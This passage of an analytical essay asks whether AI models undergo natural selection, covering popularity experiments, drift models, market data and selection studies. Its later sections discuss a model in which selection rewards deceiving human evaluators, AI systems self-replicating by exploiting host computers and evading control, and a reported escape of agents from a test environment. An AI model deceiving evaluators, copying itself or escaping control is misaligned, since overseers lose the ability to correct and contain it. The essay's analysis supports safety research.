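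van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the results and reached a more optimistic conclusion. In 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, the worse song had gained the better one's count, and in all 20 the better song then won back ground. In the pair with the most extreme swap, the better song was already slightly ahead among the later visitors in one world (75 downloads to 74) and well ahead in the other (99 to 58).

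He also split the downloads from the 2006 experiments into an earlier and a later half and, for each half, calculated the correlation between the ranking in each world and the ranking by quality. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were in the same order. The table shows his figures averaged over the eight worlds.

| | Earlier downloads | Later downloads | Later downloads if nobody saw counts |
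|---|---|---|---|
| Songs in random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Songs sorted by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The last column isn't 1 because even visitors who choose independently produce a slightly different ranking in each small sample. In the first run, the popularity ranking almost matched the quality ranking by the end. When the site sorted songs by popularity, a gap remained between the two rankings, and in one world the popularity ranking moved away from the quality ranking.

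Van de Rijt suggests that early visitors had too many songs to sample and missed the best ones, while later visitors could use the counts to find good songs. He then ran a longer experiment in which people chose between two pictures, pieces of music or texts, after he had made the less appealing one look popular. In every trial the more appealing option eventually took the lead.

His claim applies only when popularity doesn't affect how useful a product is or how easily people can find it. AI models often don't meet that condition. A phone owner may see one assistant and never hear of the others, and popular models can attract more software.

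### Random early help outside the laboratory

Field experiments show whether a lucky start has lasting effects on real websites. van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave random recipients an early success and followed what happened next. Healy (2014), in *success breeds success up to a point*, summarises the results:

- On Kickstarter, where people raise money for projects, the researchers donated to 100 of 200 new projects. Other donors then supported 70% of those projects, compared with 39% of the rest.
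- On the review site Epinions, a random subset of 305 new reviews received a "very helpful" rating from the researchers. Two weeks later those reviews had an average of 14.9 further positive ratings, and the others had 11.4.
- On Wikipedia, very productive editors who received an award at random went on to collect more awards from other editors.
- On the petition site Change.org, a dozen extra signatures had only a weak effect.

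More early donors did not bring proportionally more success. In a second Kickstarter experiment, 32% of projects without an early donor attracted other donors, compared with 74% of those with one early donor and 87% of those with four. The difference between one and four was not statistically significant. According to van de Rijt's later article, the donations did not affect how many projects reached their funding goals.

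The petition result was too uncertain to interpret, so van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016) posted 400 new petitions and gave each 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. More early signatures attracted more signers, but it took about 150 early signatures to gain one extra signer. Popularity counts alone may therefore matter little when people already have a view.

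Bad luck may also have less lasting effects than good luck. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment on more than 100,000 online comments, in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave some comments an extra positive or negative vote. An early positive vote led to more positive votes, but an early negative vote led to more votes of both kinds, and those comments ended up with about the same net score as comments that got no extra vote.

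### The neutral model

In a neutral model, competitors don't differ in any way that affects their success. Population geneticists use such models for gene variants that don't affect survival or reproduction. In a market version, each new adopter picks an earlier adopter at random and copies that person's choice. Any change in market share is then random drift.

Suppose AI models A and B have one user each, and each new person copies a randomly chosen existing user. The first newcomer is equally likely to choose A or B. If that person chooses A, two of the three users have A, so the next person has a two-thirds chance of choosing it. After ten newcomers, every split from 11–1 to 1–11 is equally likely, so an 11–1 win for A is as likely as a 6–6 tie. If the newcomers had tossed coins instead, the chance of a tie would be about 1 in 4, and the chance of an 11–1 win for A would be 1 in 1,024.

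The same rule with more competitors produces a few large winners. The second column of the table gives the average final shares when ten identical models start with one user each and very many people follow. The third column gives the lead in quality over the last model that could produce each share without any copying, in the units of the logit model used earlier. The last column gives the actual split of tokens on OpenRouter among the ten most-used open-model developers between November 2024 and November 2025, calculated from totals reported by Aubakirova and colleagues.

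| Rank | Share under random copying | Quality lead that gives the same share | Share on OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3% | 3.4 | 42.5% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 3.0 | 16.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 2.7 | 11.7% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 2.4 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 8.5% | 2.1 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 6.5% | 1.9 | 3.7% |
| 7 | 4.8% | 1.6 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 3.4% | 1.2 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 2.1% | 0.7 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0 | 2.4% |

DeepSeek, the leader on OpenRouter, had a larger share than the average winner under random copying, but about 7% of random-copying markets would have a leader with at least that share. This is not good evidence that copying determined the developers' ranking, because they entered at different times, offered different numbers of models and were not equally good.

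New competitors make the gap between winners and losers much wider. Suppose that one newcomer in ten tries a new model and the other nine copy someone at random. After 10,000 people, there are about 1,000 models. About half of them still have a single user and only 8% have ten or more, while the first model has 41% of all users on average. Scheffer, van Bavel and colleagues (2017), in *Inequality in nature and society*, similarly argue that chance alone produces large inequality in the abundance of species and in people's wealth, unless some force counteracts it.

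### Copying mixed with judgement

Real adopters also pay some attention to quality, and even a little attention changes the long-run result. In Van de Rijt's example, only 15% of people would choose option A if they decided alone, but 95% of the earliest adopters happen to choose it. If later people give equal weight to their own preference and A's current popularity, 55% of the next group choose A. Its popularity falls, so the group after that is even less likely to choose it. The mistake lasts only if later groups choose A at least as often as earlier ones did.

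The more weight people give to popularity, the slower the correction. If that weight is w, the gap between A's share and 15% shrinks in proportion to n^(w − 1), where n is the number of adopters so far. The table starts with 1,000 adopters, 95% of whom have chosen A.

| Adopters so far | A's share if popularity has half the weight | A's share if popularity has 90% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
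| 4,000 | 55% | 85% |
| 16,000 | 35% | 76% |
| 1,000,000 | 18% | 55% |

In the last column, the worse option still has most of the users after a million people have chosen. If a much better model came out in the meantime, users might never finish moving to the better of the original two. So S could be low over the few years that a generation of AI models lasts, even if Van de Rijt is right that quality wins in the end.

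But pure random copying doesn't fit the large changes in the chatbot market. ChatGPT's share of visits to seven leading chatbot websites fell by 20 percentage points between February 2025 and October 2026. If a product already had a million adopters and 76.5% of the market, random copying by everyone who came later would typically move its share by about 0.04 percentage points in total. So something must have affected many people at once. That could have been a better model, but also a news story, a new default or an employer buying a tool for thousands of staff.

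### One history can't separate luck from quality

Random copying can make a market very unequal. Hidden traits can too, if small differences in them lead to large differences in success, as van de Rijt and colleagues explain in their petition study. Extreme inequality therefore doesn't prove that the best product won or that luck decided the winner.

Knowing the full order in which people adopted the models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose models A and B again start with one user each, and the next three people choose A, A and B. Under random copying, the chance of that sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Now suppose that nobody copies, and each person independently chooses A with a fixed probability p that reflects its appeal. If we know nothing about p and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of A, A, B is the average of p²(1 − p), which is also 1/12.

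Every other sequence of adoptions also has the same probability under both explanations. In the first, A succeeded because its early users attracted more users, while in the second, A was always going to do well and each new user only revealed its appeal. The record of adoptions alone, however long, could never show which explanation was true.

Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2023), in *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records*, prove that for any model in which talent explains success over time, there is a path-dependent model that makes the same predictions. A smooth rise in a chatbot's user numbers could therefore come from either a good product or a lucky start. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the user numbers, such as an experiment or a measure of quality that doesn't depend on popularity.

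### Rankings and leaderboards

People who choose AI models can often see what others have chosen. OpenRouter ranks models by tokens used, app stores list the most downloaded apps, and OpenAI announces how many people use ChatGPT each week. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* explains that such rankings are useful as long as good products become popular early. If early popularity comes from something other than quality, later users who follow the ranking repeat the mistake.

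OpenRouter's ranking can mislead in this way because it counts tokens. A single large app can lift a model several places, and a developer who tried Grok Code Fast 1 because of its rank was partly responding to xAI's subsidy. But developers can test a model on their own work before relying on it, so most should lose only an afternoon to a misleading rank.

LMArena's blind votes make its leaderboard a better guide to quality, but a model can still gain attention by luck. If five models are equally good, random variation in the votes will put one of them first. Its developer can advertise the result, and journalists are more likely to write about the winner than about the model in fifth place.

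Requests for open models on AI Ping, the service that Li and colleagues run, were also very concentrated. In the last three months of 2025, the largest of 16 groups of models received 32% of requests and the top five received 87%. The Gini coefficient was 0.69, while random copying among 16 identical competitors would give 0.47 on average. The difference doesn't show that traits were responsible, since an early start or new competitors can also make a neutral market more unequal. Li and colleagues warn that their figures are shares of a sample of requests, not of the whole market.

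### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. On 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. The fall drew even more attention to DeepSeek, and many people probably heard of the company for the first time that day.

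R1 had traits that people wanted. It did well at mathematics and programming and showed users its reasoning before it answered. But on the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced Kimi k1.5, which it also claimed could match OpenAI's best reasoning model. Kimi got far less attention. This resembles the example of the twins, except that DeepSeek published its model's weights and Moonshot did not. Anyone could therefore check DeepSeek's claims and run R1, which gave developers and journalists more to discuss.

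DeepSeek's surge did not noticeably weaken ChatGPT, whose share of website visits rose that spring. App downloads measure how many people tried DeepSeek but are weak evidence of how many kept using it.

Developers kept using DeepSeek for longer. Its V3 and R1 models continued to handle most open-model tokens on OpenRouter until mid-2025. Over the 13 months that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens, about 2.6 times as many as Qwen, the next-largest open-model developer. On AI Ping at the end of 2025, V3 and R1 together still received the most requests, and DeepSeek's newer V3.2 came second with about 25%.

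Publicity alone probably doesn't explain a lead that lasted most of a year among people who could easily compare models. Aubakirova and colleagues credit DeepSeek's frequent new releases for the lead, and open models that stopped improving tended to lose share. The January publicity may still have mattered, because it probably led more hosts to offer DeepSeek's models. On AI Ping, 23 of 29 hosts offered V3 and R1. That made them easy to choose, although QwQ-32B shows that availability alone doesn't produce demand.

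### Downloads and variants on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download. Most models there have hardly any downloads, and a small number have millions. Downloads would follow a similar pattern if users copied each other's choices at random, but also if most models were student projects and experiments that nobody else needed.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many users a model has. Software that reinstalls a model every time it runs can add thousands of downloads for one customer, while a company that downloads a model once and uses it for a year adds only one. The site displays these counts and a list of trending models, which can make popular models more popular.

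Variants are more relevant to natural selection because they are among a model's successors. A developer can, for example, retrain a published model on medical records or compress it to run on a laptop, then publish the result. Developers may choose to adapt a model that already has many variants because it has more guides, tools and worked examples. This cumulative advantage in reproduction could make one model the ancestor of thousands of others even if a rival was just as good when both came out.

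A model's name can also obscure its ancestry. DeepSeek published the smaller models it distilled from R1 under its own name. People may have downloaded them because DeepSeek was famous, but most of their design came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Their downloads would count toward DeepSeek in a tally by developer, but toward Alibaba and Meta in a family tree based on weights.

No published study appears to have tested the popularity of open AI models against a neutral model or a model of cumulative advantage. Such a test would need more than a good fit to the distribution of downloads, since both approaches can produce a distribution in which a few AI models are very popular and many get few downloads.

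### Data that would separate luck from unmeasured quality

The most direct method would be to repeat the Music Lab design with AI models. OpenRouter could hide its usage ranking from a random group of new customers and compare their choices with everyone else's. The random group's choices would measure each model's appeal, including qualities that benchmarks miss, without the influence of popularity. Customers would still have heard of the famous models, so the experiment would work best with new releases from little-known developers.

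A second experiment could copy the Kickstarter design. Hugging Face could feature a random half of the new models that pass a basic quality check, then count every model's downloads and variants a year later. The two halves would be equally good on average, so if the featured models still had more variants after the extra attention ended, the difference would measure cumulative advantage. A gap of only two variants per model, however, would do little to explain how one model comes to have thousands.

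Existing records may contain accidental experiments of the same kind. If a website's front page lists ten trending models, the tenth and eleventh are almost equally popular, but only the tenth appears there. Across hundreds of such lists, the two should be about equally good on average, so a lasting difference in their later use would come from visibility. A company could publish the daily lists needed for this comparison without revealing anything about individual customers.

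Quality ratings would also help if people made them before a model became popular. In the week of release, testers could compare new models with the names hidden, using the long tasks that benchmarks leave out. If those ratings predicted use a year later much better than early downloads did, quality would be the more likely explanation. If early downloads still predicted later use among models with the same ratings, the cause could be cumulative advantage or a trait that the testers missed, and researchers would need to boost some models at random to tell which.

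## Whether AI models form a full or a marginal Darwinian population

S can be high for some AI models and low for others, because people choose among them in different ways. A developer on OpenRouter can compare dozens of models in an afternoon, while the owner of a new phone may see only one assistant. The table places four populations by rough judgement, because no published study appears to have measured S for any of them.

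| Population | S | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that developers and firms buy through programming interfaces | Fairly high | Moderate | The leading models on OpenRouter changed every few months in 2025 |
| Consumer assistants | Low among the leaders | Moderate | Copilot and ChatGPT ran on closely related weights but had very different numbers of users |
| Open-weight models and their variants | Probably middling | Low | Many companies host the same weights, but early popularity may feed on itself |
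| Versions that a laboratory compares before release | High | Fairly high | Candidates face the same tests and have no brand or users yet |

Models sold through programming interfaces score fairly high on S, the degree to which differences in success depend on the models' own traits, because buyers can test them and switch easily. Subsidies like xAI's, and perhaps trust in familiar makers, lower S. It is probably also lower among established firms that buy through a single cloud provider.

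For consumer assistants, the comparison between Copilot and ChatGPT counts most, because it is close to a test of how copies of the same model fare in different products. Claude's biggest gain in share also came during a burst of publicity. But Gemini's image generator and the protests over GPT-4o are evidence that traits matter to some users. The low placement on S applies to differences among the leading assistants over a year or two, and S is probably higher across chatbots as a whole.

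Open-weight models are hard to place. Any company can host them, which evens out distribution and should raise S, but nobody has tested how much merit explains which models developers adapt. In other ways they are closer to a paradigm population than the other three, because each variant descends from a parent and starts with its weights. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation in AI will come from copying errors or from designers. Cells copy DNA with at most about one error in ten billion base pairs per generation, and computers also copy files very accurately. Among open models, nearly all the variation comes from people who retrain or compress a model on purpose.

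Laboratories publish little about how they choose between candidate versions, but the candidates run on the same machines and answer the same questions. This favours high S, meaning that success depends mostly on a model's own traits. Noisy tests or a senior researcher's preference can still decide a close contest. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents rewrite themselves, is better documented. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a new version and tests that version on coding benchmarks. Boudry's reading, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, is that those scores largely determine which agents produce offspring.

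### From adoption to successors

In the market, S has so far meant the effect of traits on use, but natural selection requires an effect on successors. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) argues that use leads to successors. A customer who chooses OpenAI's model over DeepSeek's gives OpenAI revenue, helps finance the software around the model and may influence other people's choices. A satisfied customer buys the next version, so the model in effect reproduces. On this account, selection favours both usefulness and flattery.

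A rich developer releases a successor to a failed model as readily as to a popular one. Popularity doesn't guarantee that a design survives either, as the withdrawal of GPT-4o showed. Adoption may have more influence on how closely the next model resembles the last one than on whether there is one, because a developer has less reason to change a design that sells.

A weak link between adoption and successors reduces the effect of traits on successors. Suppose traits explain 25% of the variation in adoption, and adoption explains 16% of the variation in the number of successors. The correlations are the square roots of these figures, 0.5 and 0.4. If traits affect successors only through adoption, and the other causes are unrelated to one another, the correlation between traits and successors is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Traits then explain only 4% of the variation in successors.

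Traits also affect successors without going through the market, because engineers run their own tests and carry forward the designs that score well, even if few customers used them. The laboratory's choices may therefore shape later models more than customers do, and S is high for this kind of selection.

### The argument from low S to marginal status

The leading consumer assistants form a marginal Darwinian population by Godfrey-Smith's definition because they have low S, meaning that differences in their success depend little on their intrinsic traits. There is an argument that this should reassure people. Suppose phone contracts decide which assistants spread, and phone makers ignore how the assistants behave. A cautious assistant might get the contract one year and a reckless one another year. The covariance between success and recklessness in the Price equation would then be positive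 in some years and negative in others, averaging zero. Recklessness could still become common by luck, but there would be no steady selection for either honesty or recklessness, and Hendrycks's forecast needs steady selection for recklessness.

The argument fails for any trait that influences placement. A phone maker that earns money from advertising might prefer an assistant that keeps people on their phones longer. Every contract would then favor that trait, and it would spread even though users had never asked for it.

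It also leaves out the Price equation's second term, inheritance. If every developer makes each new version a little more independent of human supervision than the last, independence rises across the whole population, even if S is low and all the developers are equally successful.

Engineers can also build complex models without selection in the market. A useful mutation disappears when its carriers die out, but a developer can reuse a good technique from a model that nobody bought. If AI models form only a marginal Darwinian population, that is a reason to doubt that competition for users will produce elaborate adaptations for winning them, but the models could still become complex.

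### Weak selection in a small population

A trait with a small effect on success can still spread if the effect lasts for many generations. Whether it spreads also depends on the size of the population, because drift is stronger in small populations.

Imagine a market with a fixed number of models, N. At each step one model gets a successor, which replaces a randomly chosen model. Half of the models start with some trait, and having it makes a model r times as likely to get the next successor. Whenever the number of models with the trait changes, the odds are r to 1 that it goes up. The chance that the trait eventually spreads to every model is

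1 / (1 + r^(−N/2))

| Advantage from the trait | 10 models | 100 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (r = 1.01) | 51% | 62% | 99% |
| 5% (r = 1.05) | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% (r = 1.2) | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In a market of ten models, a 5% advantage gives an improvement only slightly better than even odds of spreading. Suppose an adaptation needs twenty such improvements in a row. The chance that all twenty spread is about 19% in a market of 100 models and about 1 in 100,000 in a market of ten.

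Low S makes drift even stronger. Suppose ten equally good models have ten successors in total, but by luck one model has five, five have one each and four have none. The variance in the number of successors is 2, twice what random copying would typically produce. Population geneticists divide the population size by this variance, so drift in these ten models is about as strong as it would normally be in five.

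Weak selection eventually outweighs luck if luck is independent from one version to the next. Suppose a trait adds 0.1 to the log ratio between two model families in every version, and luck adds or subtracts about 0.87. After n versions, the trait has contributed 0.1n, while luck, which partly cancels out, has contributed about 0.87√n. The two are equal after (0.87/0.1)² ≈ 76 versions, which would take 19 years at four versions a year. The objection that weak selection adds up therefore matters little for consumer assistants. It matters much more for open-weight variants, which number in the thousands, and for candidates inside a laboratory, which engineers can produce and discard quickly.

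For drift, a million running copies of one AI model behave more like a single individual than a million, so counting each copy as an individual would overstate the population's size. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a lineage's copies share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect all of them at once. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of leaving three successors and a 10% chance of leaving none. If copies fail independently, the lineage grows on average by a factor of 2.7 per generation. If they all fail together, the first bad generation ends the lineage.

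*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that selection is also slow when the better lineage starts out rare. A lineage that begins as one model in a thousand and has a 5% advantage needs about 142 generations to reach half the population. The paper compares this with two faster processes. In Lamarckian evolution, successors inherit what their parents learned. In agent-directed evolution, the systems also generate and select variants themselves. Both can run inside one company without competition for users. The paper warns that systems that evolve in these ways may also arrive sooner at whatever behaviour a mistaken test rewards.

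### Selection among firms

The calculation of 76 versions assumes that luck is independent for each version, but many extrinsic advantages persist. GPT-5, for example, took over GPT-4o's app, brand and users. If a brand adds 0.87 to the log ratio in every version, it has added 8.7 after ten versions, while the trait has added only 1. In that case, the model family with the stronger company behind it wins even if its rival has the better trait.

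A trait can spread because the models that have it also have an advantage such as better distribution. Biologists call a similar process hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it lies close to a useful gene on the same chromosome. If the company with the best distribution happens to build models that flatter users, flattery can reach most users even if it attracted none of them.

One response is to treat the firm as the competitor. Pilgrim and colleagues, whose 2026 experiment is described below, cite the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter for the idea that market competition is an evolutionary process. An AI company sold whole to new owners would keep its staff, money and name. Brand and wealth are extrinsic to a model but much closer to intrinsic for a firm, so S could be high among firms while it is low among their models.

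The traits under selection would then include company policies. Suppose the first assistant on the market keeps most of its users for years. A firm that skips two months of safety testing can release first and keep those users. Its model is no better than its rivals', so S among the models is low, but the firm has still gained from its haste. If surviving firms keep the policy and others copy it, later models will receive less testing. This is close to what Hendrycks fears, although the selected trait belongs to the company.

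Firms make a poor Darwinian population in other respects, however. Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies as marginal cases because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Firms are similar, though they occasionally have something like offspring, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. But there are only a few leading AI firms, so drift is strong, and a new chief executive can reverse a policy in a week. The more plausible mechanism is imitation, in which firms copy a successful rival's policies whether or not those policies caused its success.

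### An experiment with simulated markets

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues deliberately produced selection among AI agents. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, such as finding the difference between two products. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

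In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, each token of output cost one unit and wrong answers cost nothing. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, and its prompt was a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents were not told about the payments and had no memory or feedback, so they could not plan to exploit the rules.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
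|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

These are averages over ten runs. S was high by design in both markets, because the agents faced the same questions and none had a brand or a contract. High S produced accurate agents under one payment rule and nearly useless ones under the other. The second market did not penalize accuracy itself, but accuracy collapsed because agents that write out less of their working also make more mistakes. Surviving prompts included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory".

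In the third condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. Chance alone eliminated about two-thirds of the founding lineages, and the largest remaining one made up 32% of the final population on average. Accuracy also rose, though the rise was not statistically significant. Pilgrim and colleagues can't rule out that the model rewriting the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. If it did, the rise would fall under the second term of the Price equation, which covers changes in a trait that happen without selection.

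The experiment used one model and one simple task, and the researchers adjusted several settings in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or talk with one another. The experiment shows that selection can work on AI agents when S is high, but not that S is high in real markets. Customers who check answers would also stop buying from an agent that is right 10% of the time.

### A mathematical model of self-designing AI

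Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that design their own successors. He defines a program's fitness as the computing power that people allot to its descendants. Because new designs may differ greatly from their parents, he places programs on an endlessly branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier design. The amount of program n in the next generation is

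y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

Here y_m(t) is the amount of program m at time t, f_m is its fitness, and Q_nm is the probability that m designs n as its successor. People control f, but the programs determine Q.

A program's long-run success depends on how fast its whole lineage grows. Suppose one program leaves three descendants, each of which leaves one in every later generation, while another program leaves one descendant, and every program after it leaves two. After ten generations the first lineage has grown threefold and the second 512-fold. Harris calls the long-run growth factor per generation the lineage exponent, which is 1 for the first program and 2 for the second.

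Average fitness doesn't have to rise in this model, because programs might design worse successors. Harris proves that the average converges to the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed probability, η, of leaving a "locked" copy that only ever copies itself and keeps the original's fitness. He calls the second condition η-locking.

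Harris then supposes that fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. Under the same conditions, both rise to their maximum. Even if capability can contribute up to 10 and deception only up to 1, the population still becomes as deceptive as it can be. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests, which would remove this reward for deceiving people, though programs might still learn to exploit the tests.

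Harris's equation assigns a fixed fitness to each program and contains no chance, so there is no drift, and even a tiny advantage eventually wins. With ten real models, luck could easily erase the small reward for deception. Harris leaves open how people decide on fitness, so brand or placement could be part of it. But a locked copy keeps the original's fitness only if the causes of that fitness stay with it. It would keep the company's brand and contracts only if the same company ran it. The theorem could describe a lineage that succeeds because of its owner.

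### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in open environments without such control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains that the most successful AI in an ecosystem is the one that best persists and spreads. Such a system might also search the internet for code that would help it replicate, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other lineages.

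In both scenarios, an AI's success depends on its own traits. A market driven by contracts and brands fits neither scenario, because people control which models spread but don't choose them for their traits.

Müller and colleagues think that openly published models are moving towards the ecosystem scenario, because they are easy to copy and many different users decide which variants succeed. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and their different tastes pulled lineages in different directions. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that one selfish type will emerge everywhere. That depends on how much the breeders' tastes overlap. Many role-play users want a model that rarely refuses, for example, and this shared preference could push many lineages the same way.

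Müller and colleagues also object that breeders selected animals for traits such as coat colour or milk, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only choose chess moves, so they are weak evidence about agents that write code and operate computers.

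The debate continued in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong because evaluators see only a system's behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails badly once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have only a 1% chance of revealing the failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that evaluators mostly see behaviour, but points out that dog breeders also worked for millennia without understanding genetics. A dog breeder's mistake affected one litter at a time, though, while a released model can reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks.

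Boudry also says that once a language model is in use, its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This is plausible if adoption has little effect on successors. But he relies on consumers, along with companies and regulators, to push AI towards obedience and helpfulness, and consumers can only do this if adoption does affect successors. He could reconcile these claims by saying that laboratories do most of the selecting, since he notes that they retrain models that behave deceptively. That answer doesn't fully account for the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because users' approval had become part of the training signal.

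### Safety at either end of the scale

When a model's success depends mostly on its own traits (high S), selection can favor honest models as easily as flattering ones, depending on what buyers or developers reward. According to Marginal Revolution, consumers will probably exert fairly benign pressure, but armies are a concern because they will pay for models that kill effectively and follow orders without question.

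Another problem with low S is that bad models keep their users. If a default assistant gives dangerous medical advice and most people never change the default, competition won't remove it, so a regulator or the company itself has to act.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings will be hard to use in regulation without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model. An estimate of S would be useful in this assessment only if the assessors said which population it described and over what period.

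An estimate of how much an AI model's own traits matter to its success could become useless if control over its copying changed. An AI that copied itself onto other people's computers would gain nothing from its maker's brand or phone contracts. Luck would still matter, because some machines would be easier to break into than others, but skill at finding and exploiting them would matter much more. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They add that imperfect attempts to stop such systems would favour the ones that evade control, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under complete, centralised human control.

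Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AI systems would help hunt the others. Commenters on his July post objected that OpenAI's agents had already broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That incident is evidence that agents can escape their developers' control, but natural selection would also require escaped agents to leave successors that inherit whatever helped them escape. In such a population, S could be high from the start.
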